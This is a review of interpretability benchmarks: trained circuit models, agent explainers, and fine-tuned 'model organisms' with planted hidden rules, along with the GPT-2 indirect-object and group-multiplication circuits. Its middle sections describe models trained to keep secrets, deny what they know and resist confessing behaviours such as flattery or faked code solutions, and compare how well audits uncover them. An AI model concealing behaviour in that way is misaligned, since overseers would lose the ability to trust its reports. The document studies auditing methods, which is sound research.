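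Most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and the model uses only a small part of its capacity. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can't sensibly tune a method on networks so unlike trained ones. Ordinary training would produce realistic weights, but the network might learn a mechanism other than the intended one. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers while pushing them towards a chosen mechanism.

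The researchers first assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as one of the four attention heads in a layer. During training, they run the program and the network on one input, but replace a variable in the program and the activation of its assigned component with their values from a second input. Suppose the program is `frac_prevs`, the first input is "x a c x" and the second is "c x x a". The program normally returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 for the first input. If `is_x` instead takes its values from the second input, 0, 1, 1, 0, the program returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network should give the same output when the component assigned to `is_x` takes its activation from the second input.

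This procedure, interchange intervention training, can produce a network in which units left out of the reference circuit still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds the outputs of three units. The assigned unit computes 3x + 2, and the two spare units compute x and −x. The network passes every test of the assigned unit because the outputs of the spare units cancel. But if x is 4 and the spare unit that computes x takes its value from an input of 1, the output changes from 14 to 14 + 1 − 4 = 11.

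Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by testing the spare components too. Their version, strict interchange intervention training, reduces three errors:

- D(P(b; V ← s), N(b; C ← s)), the difference between the program and the network when both swap a variable
- D(y, N(b; U ← s)), the change in the answer when the network swaps a spare component
- D(y, N(b)), the ordinary error with no swap

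P is the program, N is the network, b is the main input and s is the input that supplies the replacement. V is a variable, C is the component assigned to it, and U is a component with no assigned variable. D measures the difference between two outputs, and y is the correct answer for b. In the main models, the weight on the spare-component error ranged from 0.4 to 10, while the other two errors each had a weight of 1.

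InterpBench contains 86 models. Gupta and colleagues based 85 of them on Tracr programs, of which GPT-4 wrote 26 and 59 came from TracrBench. The remaining model follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers proposed for a grammatical task in GPT-2, an early language model. The published tests of the benchmark use 16 of the Tracr-based models, and some also use the model based on the GPT-2 circuit.

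Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models until they passed every swap in the validation data. In a further check, swapping a spare component changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and in most models it never did. Swapping an assigned component usually changed the output in every case. But one assigned component had almost no effect, so a method could be penalized for reasonably leaving it out.

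Setting spare components to zero gave less reassuring results. In one model, this changed the answer at least 75% of the time for half of the spare components. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero an unreliable replacement. Their training allows a spare component to contribute a constant. If a component always outputs 5 and a later layer subtracts 5, swapping in its output from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the result. Such a component belongs in the circuit only if the circuit has to explain constants as well as differences between inputs.

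The evidence of realism is more limited. In the InterpBench-style model for `frac_prevs`, the weights in one layer were distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained model than like those of the Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC, a method for finding circuits, on all three kinds of model. They replaced the activations of the components it rejected with their averages and measured accuracy at different settings. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracy of the InterpBench-style models followed that of ordinary models more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr models did.

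Neither result shows that the InterpBench models compute in a natural way. Two networks can have similar distributions of weights and very different mechanisms. The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they passed every swap. Such small gradients may put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on ordinary models.

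### Scoring a circuit

Tests of circuit-finding methods usually compare edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Precision and recall apply to edges in the same way as to words that annotators marked. If the reference has 4 edges and a method returns 3 of them plus 2 others, its precision is 3/5 = 0.6 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75.

These scores depend on how many edges the method returns. Most methods give every edge a score and leave the user to choose a cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cutoffs. The curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included as the cutoff becomes less strict. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

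Suppose the network in the example has 10 possible edges, and the method ranks them in the order true, true, false, true, false, true, followed by four false ones. Taking the top five gives the precision and recall above. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a true edge and a false edge. The four true edges rank above 6, 6, 5 and 4 false ones, so the true edge ranks higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

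When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still produce a useless circuit. Suppose 4 of 1,000 edges are true, and the method ranks 20 false edges above them and the other false edges below. The AUROC is 976/996 ≈ 0.98, but the top 20 edges are all false, and taking the top 24 to include every true edge gives a precision of only 0.17. A database should therefore also report precision and recall at a realistic cutoff.

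Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on the 16 models. ACDC works backwards from the output, testing each edge by intervention and removing those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. A variant averages the gradients over several points, as Integrated Gradients does. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can remove, and a second version does the same for edges.

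ACDC did significantly better than every method except the variant of edge attribution patching that averages gradients. A randomly drawn ACDC result would be better than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which mostly tested against circuits that researchers had found by hand, found no clear difference between these two methods.

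Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and the averaged-gradient variant are equally good on these tasks, but they only failed to find a difference, which is weaker evidence. They also describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that fails on such simple models won't be faithful on large ones. The small gradients make this doubtful. Plain edge attribution patching performed poorly, perhaps partly because of the unusual training rather than a weakness that would matter elsewhere. Where no reference circuit exists, benchmarks such as MIB have to score a circuit by how faithfully it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

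### Explaining what components do

A perfect score for edges would show that a method had found the right parts of the `frac_prevs` model, but not that anyone understood that one part detects x and the other averages. *FIND*, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues, tests tools that automatically describe neurons and other components. As Gupta and colleagues explain, the tool can query a function with inputs of its choice and has to describe what the function does. This tests whether the tool can design informative queries, but the description covers only the function's inputs and outputs, not its mechanism.

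*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to parts of a circuit. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench models with 163 components in total. An agent, here a language model that can write and run code, receives a circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component's role in words, assign the component one of five labels, and say what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers by tracing each component back to its line in the RASP program. They left out the circuit based on GPT-2 because an agent might remember published accounts of it.

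The five labels are indicator (detects a property), aggregator (summarises several positions), router (moves information to another position), mapper (transforms each position separately) and combiner (merges several signals). In the `frac_prevs` model, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE that observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, trying up to three hypotheses per component. On the MLP in `frac_prevs`, HyVE found that the output for x differed from the output for other letters by about 2.65, while the other letters differed from one another by at most 0.07. It proposed that the MLP detects x. When it replaced the MLP's activation for x with its activation for another letter, the model's output moved 97% of the way to what it would have been for that letter. The reverse replacement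 moved the output 99% of the way.

The table shows HyVE's results when controlled by each of four language models. In the description score, a partly correct description gets half marks. "Code" is the share of the agent's code runs that produced no error.

| Language model | Label | Description | Task | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
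| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because most components of each type share the same label. Of the 43 attention components, 32 are aggregators and 11 are routers. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers. An agent that called every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right in 104 of 163 cases, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen's 67% is barely better. The descriptions are a stronger test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them.

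Language models also judged the descriptions and the tasks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored each answer separately, and Khan and colleagues used the lower score so that neither model could inflate the scores of its own answers. On a sample of answers, the models' scores agreed well with people's, at 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most failures came after the agents had formed a hypothesis. In a hand-checked sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. One of the weaker plans was for the hypothesis that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the proposed experiment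 didn't test whether the component used earlier tokens.

A good score doesn't prove that an agent tested its explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from HyVE, Claude's task score fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and GPT-5.4's only from 0.63 to 0.60. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the examples alone. Such an answer may be correct, but it explains the examples rather than the network. A benchmark could distinguish the two kinds of explanation by including pairs of networks that give the same outputs through different mechanisms.

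Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer when its activity merely correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and the reference roles came from the researchers' experiments rather than from a program.

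## Models trained to follow a known hidden rule

Researchers can't specify the mechanism of a full-sized language model as they did for the small models in InterpBench, but they can control its behaviour. They fine-tune it, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, until it follows a rule, keeps a secret or shows a bias. They then test whether an auditor who doesn't know what the model was trained to do can find out using an interpretability method. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

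The reference explanation is the rule in the training data. Tests on new inputs can confirm that the model behaves as the rule predicts, but nobody knows the mechanism that carries out the rule. Suppose researchers train a model to recommend new cars that get more than 35 miles per gallon and used cars that get 35 or less. The model might check the two facts separately and then combine them, or it might treat new and used cars as two different tasks. Its answers would be the same either way. Researchers can therefore use such a model to test whether a method identifies what the decisions depend on, but not whether it finds the right circuit.

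### Secrets and the black-box baseline

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they know it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender. The third obeys an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and refuses to reveal the instruction. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange and the output of one technique, then guessed the secret.

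Some of the techniques were white-box, meaning they use the model's internals. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, each with a description. Other techniques were black-box, using only inputs and outputs. The simplest is prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue.

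On ordinary questions, the white-box techniques helped the auditor in most settings. The same readings taken from the models before fine-tuning didn't help, except slightly for Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information must therefore have come from the fine-tuning. But when the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling revealed the gender and the coded instruction over 90% of the time, more often than any white-box technique. Almost no technique revealed the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without computing anything about the secret, so there may be nothing for these techniques to read.

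The tests need a black-box baseline because an auditor who has both a chat window and a white-box tool may get the answer from the chat window. The tool's contribution is only what it adds to the same questions and answers. Suppose an auditor with a logit lens names the user's gender correctly in 80% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. This result doesn't show that the lens is useful if prefilling the model's answer gives 90%.

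### Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "elicitation confounder" and present a benchmark designed to control for it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, each to answer one of three yes-or-no questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every case has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five numeric.

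For each model, Zhong and colleagues chose a decision tree at random that checks between one and four of the fields, then trained the model on 100,000 cases labeled with the tree's answers. The training cases used about 1,000 wordings, and the test cases used another. They kept only the models that agreed with their tree in more than 95% of test cases.

The training also controlled how much a model reveals when questioned. A third of the models learned to answer only yes or no, another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a reason from a second tree with entirely different fields. If the car model described earlier belonged to the last group, it might answer "yes, because it is white and has more than five seats".

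The auditor, GPT-5.1, receives ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one method's output for the same cases, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other cases. Accuracy is the share of these cases where its prediction matches the audited model's decision. Field F1 compares the fields in the auditor's rule with those in the planted tree. The table gives average scores in percent, and the field F1 scores are for the models that learned no reasons.

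| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy: no reasons | Accuracy: true reasons | Accuracy: false reasons | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Prefilled reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
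| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| None, with tree search instead of GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

In the black-box method, called the prefilled reason, the auditor starts the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and reads the rest. This worked best when the models had learned to give true reasons, and did worse than no extra information when they had learned to give false ones. Relevance patching, which modifies how the gradient passes back through the network, was the best white-box method in all three groups. The plain gradient also helped, but the SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps how internal features influence one another) made little difference or did slightly worse than no extra information.

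Relevance patching improved field F1 much more than accuracy, because knowing which fields matter isn't enough to predict decisions. A tree with four fields has 15 decision points, too many to work out from ten examples. For these trees, relevance patching raised field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the accuracy gains. The tree search was about as accurate as GPT-5.1 with the gradient, even though it has no access to the model's internals. It generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and takes a vote among them. It had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, but its success shows that GPT-5.1 hadn't extracted all the information in the ten decisions.

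This weakens an argument that Zhong and colleagues base on a theorem. Let D be the ten decisions, V any reason the model gave, W the output of a white-box tool, and Y the model's decision on a new case X. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y when D, V and X are already available. If I is 0.02, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If I is 0, it can't raise accuracy at all. But "Acc" here means the accuracy of the best possible predictor. A weaker one, such as GPT-5.1, could benefit from a tool that only presents the evidence in the ten decisions more clearly. The gap in field F1, 78.4% for relevance patching against 68.0% for the tree search, is harder to explain this way.

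Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other methods failed. For 80 of the car models, they measured what the variation in each method's importance scores for the five two-valued fields depended on. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation with relevance patching, 19% with the gradient and 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored, so "brand" would tend to get a similar score whether or not the model used it.

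The comparison favours attribution methods, since the answer is a list of input fields. Zhong and colleagues also had to cut down the circuit traces so that GPT-5.1 could read them, and a better presentation might have helped. They gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve the auditor. The agent tried 78 versions, some with SAE features, but the resulting auditor was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

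### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), allows a freer investigation than Pando, whose auditor can't choose its questions. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some fake solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from fictional documents that describe it.

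Many of the models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, either by example alone or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if a language model judged any guess to be correct. This is generous for behaviours as easy to guess as flattery.

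| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without help writing prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In another technique, it writes what the user might say. These techniques helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.

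Five of the tools were white-box. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, agents did about four percentage points worse with these tools than without them. Honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, did the most harm. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

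One case shows that the apparent benefit of reading a model's internals depends heavily on the baseline. Some models criticise proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's activations). Prefilling and text completion with many prompts, neither of which reads internals, each led to success in 15 runs.

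An audit can fail even when the tool finds relevant evidence. In a model that faked its programming solutions, the SAE detected features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A database that records only the auditor's final guess can't distinguish a tool's failure from an investigator's, so it should also score the tool's output.

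### Visible traces of fine-tuning

A black-box baseline shows whether a secret leaks through conversation, but not whether fine-tuning has made the secret unusually easy to read from the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this with 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They fed 10,000 passages of random web text to each model and to its original version, then averaged the differences between the two sets of activations over the first five tokens.

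The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues converted the difference into words, the top result was "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to give a baking method.

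An agent with these readings and five questions identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models. Without the readings, the best agent managed 39% with 50 questions. The method far outperformed this black-box baseline, but it works by detecting what the training data were about. A behaviour that emerged from broad training might leave no such trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or none.

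Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along the difference with the original model's value. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the difference lies entirely in the first. If the fine-tuned model has (5, 2) and the original has (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). This replacement made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if they had overfit. The third model was so different from its original that replacing almost any part of its activations did harm, so its web text result was inconclusive.

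The objection applies less to Pando, where a trace of this kind would reveal that the training was about cars, which the auditor already knows, but not which of the ten fields matter. Studies of secrets are more vulnerable to it because the training may be about the secret itself. Cywiński and colleagues report that white-box methods were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word in an earlier version of their study, before they mixed in unrelated conversations. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped mainly with models trained on documents, where Minder and colleagues had found clear traces. But the best black-box tools also did much better on those models, so those models may simply be easier to audit.

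### Attempts to make the tests more realistic

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents, the traces became much weaker, and with 40,000 unrelated texts their agents mostly failed. But some models also learned the false facts less well, so the behaviour may have become weaker and harder to detect.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by adjusting the training so that different versions of a model showed a behaviour about equally often. Their models repeated false baking facts, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference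 in four.

Two other approaches made the behaviours harder to detect. The first built the behaviour into the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers. The second trained a different model on the outputs of a model that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for models trained the second way, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models trained on another model's outputs avoid the odd style of the original training data because they learn from more natural text.

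A harder test may not be more realistic, since nobody knows how visible a naturally acquired behaviour would be. The models were also small, with about a billion weights, and the behaviours were harmless. Still, the results are a good reason for a database to include several versions of each behaviour and to record how each model was trained and how often it shows the behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's car models and found that their conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. The models' written reasoning on unrelated maths problems had also become easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO) repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most,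 so damage to the models may partly explain its poor result in Pando, although the evidence is only a correlation.

Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because their models picked up its style. Their alternative is to blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned.

Here q is the fraction of the fine-tuning change that is kept, so a weight that was 2 originally and 3 after fine-tuning becomes 2.8 at q = 0.8. In a model that recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong as before at q = 0.8, and the model's other scores had begun to return to normal. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak for the model to count as a valid test case.

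They also audited 163 models with planted medical biases and found no simple relationship between a model's quality and how easy its bias was to detect. Among models with a racial bias, the activations of those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among models with a gender bias, those that were better at conversation revealed less. Preserving a model's abilities makes it a better stand-in for a real one, but doesn't make the test consistently harder or easier.

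Behaviours that nobody planted provide another check on these results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed its inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped in audits of fine-tuned models, but here none of them improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. Visible traces left by fine-tuning could explain the difference, but so could the task, because predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what caused the behaviour. The activation descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but they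 connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

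## Explanations researchers have found in ordinary models

For a behaviour that nobody planted in a model, the only available reference explanation is one that researchers have worked out by experiment. They have published several such explanations, which a database could include. But a published explanation may be incomplete or true only of certain inputs, so a method that produces a different explanation may be right. The best-known published explanation describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads.

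### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how this model finishes a sentence like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

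A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in seven classes do something similar.

| Class of heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and pass on where |
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
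| Induction | Use that record to find the first "John" by a second route |
| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

The researchers worked backwards from the output using what they call path patching. This replaces a head's activation with the value it has on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen connections to later components. If patching the direct connection from a head to the output lowers the logit difference, the head contributes to the answer directly. Three heads stood out, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and position within the layer. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers fed them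 names and looked at what they wrote to the output. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers then looked for heads that influence what the name movers attend to, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. The position comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When they patched in a false position from those heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

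Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They disabled all three name movers at once to check for others, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had taken over. They suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### The circuit's test results

Faithfulness, one of Wang and colleagues' three tests, compares the full model with the circuit alone, with every other head fixed at its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. The full model scored 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of its performance. But a smaller circuit came within 0.1. It leaves out 13 of the 26 heads, including all the backup and negative name movers, and keeps only two heads each from the duplicate token and induction classes. A database that used only this test would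 have ranked the smaller circuit higher.

The second test, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, each enough to produce a logit difference of 3, and a circuit lists only one. The circuit and the model then both have a logit difference of 3. If a tester removes the listed copy from both, the circuit falls to 0 while the model stays at 3, because it still has the other copy. If a circuit is complete, its logit difference should stay close to the model's whichever of the circuit's components the tester removes from both.

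Wang and colleagues could not try every set of components, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. They tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then used a search algorithm to build sets one component at a time, making the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The smaller circuit had similarly large gaps under this search, although it did much worse than the full circuit on the random sets and whole classes.

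The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. For every head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This rules out irrelevant heads, but a 1% change is weak evidence that a head is important.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors did not come from simply adding a sentence. The result supports the general account, but the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without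 the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which the original analysis did not cover.

The largest known gap concerns the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit but kept running in every experiment. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

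### The circuit as an answer key

Despite these gaps, researchers have used hand-found circuits like this one to score automated methods, including in the early comparison that found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The score depends on which version of the circuit is used as the answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 18 heads in six classes, which leaves out the original's eight backup heads. A method that returned exactly those 18 heads would have a recall of 1 against this key, but only 18/26 = 0.69 against the original. A method that also returned MLPs would lose precision against both keys, although the model can't do the task without MLPs.

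A later paper, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its sentences right and describes about 80% as the expected level, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The two figures may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if "Mary" was more likely than "John", even if some other word was more likely than both. A stricter rule would give a lower figure, and different sentences might too. Readers could not tell whether the figures conflict from a database that recorded only "the model can do this task", without the sentences and the scoring rule.

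The circuit also looked weaker under a different test. Causal scrubbing replaces a model's activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher who applied it to this circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong, and its author was unsure how to interpret the numbers. It is therefore weak evidence against the circuit, but it is the kind of result that someone who read only the original paper would miss.

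This evidence counts against the claim that the 26 listed heads are the full mechanism, but it doesn't refute the specific claim that head 9.9 copies names. A database should record the two claims separately, because a method's results could reasonably contradict the first and support the second.

### The group multiplication dispute

Small networks ought to make better reference cases, since researchers can examine every weight. One popular task is to combine two permutations, which mathematicians call multiplication in a group. For example, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 shuffles of five cards, and so 14,400 pairs. The networks in the dispute have a single hidden layer.

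Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the network multiplies matrices. Each shuffle can be written as a matrix, and multiplying two shuffles' matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies this combined matrix by the matrix of the answer's reverse and takes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. With the simplest matrices, the trace is the number of cards back in their original places. The right answer scores 5 because its reverse undoes the combined shuffle and returns all five cards to their places, while a wrong answer scores at most 3.

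The evidence looked strong. The trained network used a more compact version of these matrices, along with a value that records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The traces predicted by these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its outputs. Keeping only this part of the outputs reduced the network's error on the test measure by 70%. The network's weights for reading the shuffles used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, exactly as many as the two representations need. Removing the components that the explanation relied on destroyed the network's performance.

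In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that units in the hidden layer gave the same value to every shuffle in a family that mathematicians call a coset. In the simplest cosets, every shuffle moves the card in one particular position to another.

One of their examples amounts to a test of whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first shuffle moves this card to some position k, and the second moves the card in some position j to position 1. The card makes the full journey only if j = k. A unit adds one value for each shuffle:

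| Position (k or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle, by k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle, by j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If k and j are both 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If k = 2 and j = 4, the sum is −4, which means the card ended up elsewhere. The first unit still outputs 0, because it does so for any negative sum, but a second unit with the signs reversed outputs 4. Both units output 0 only if the card has moved from 5 to 1. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final positions in this way identifies the combined shuffle.

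Stander and colleagues said they had completely reverse engineered the network, and they ran causal experiments to test the explanation. They found it troubling that two groups could study such a simple network and disagree.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had found real features of the network. In this account, the network uses a small set of points that the matrices move onto one another. For the most common matrices, these are five evenly spaced points. A unit's value for a shuffle depends on where the shuffle's matrix moves one of the points, so the values come from matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. All shuffles that move the point to the same place have the same value, which produces the families that Stander and colleagues had found.

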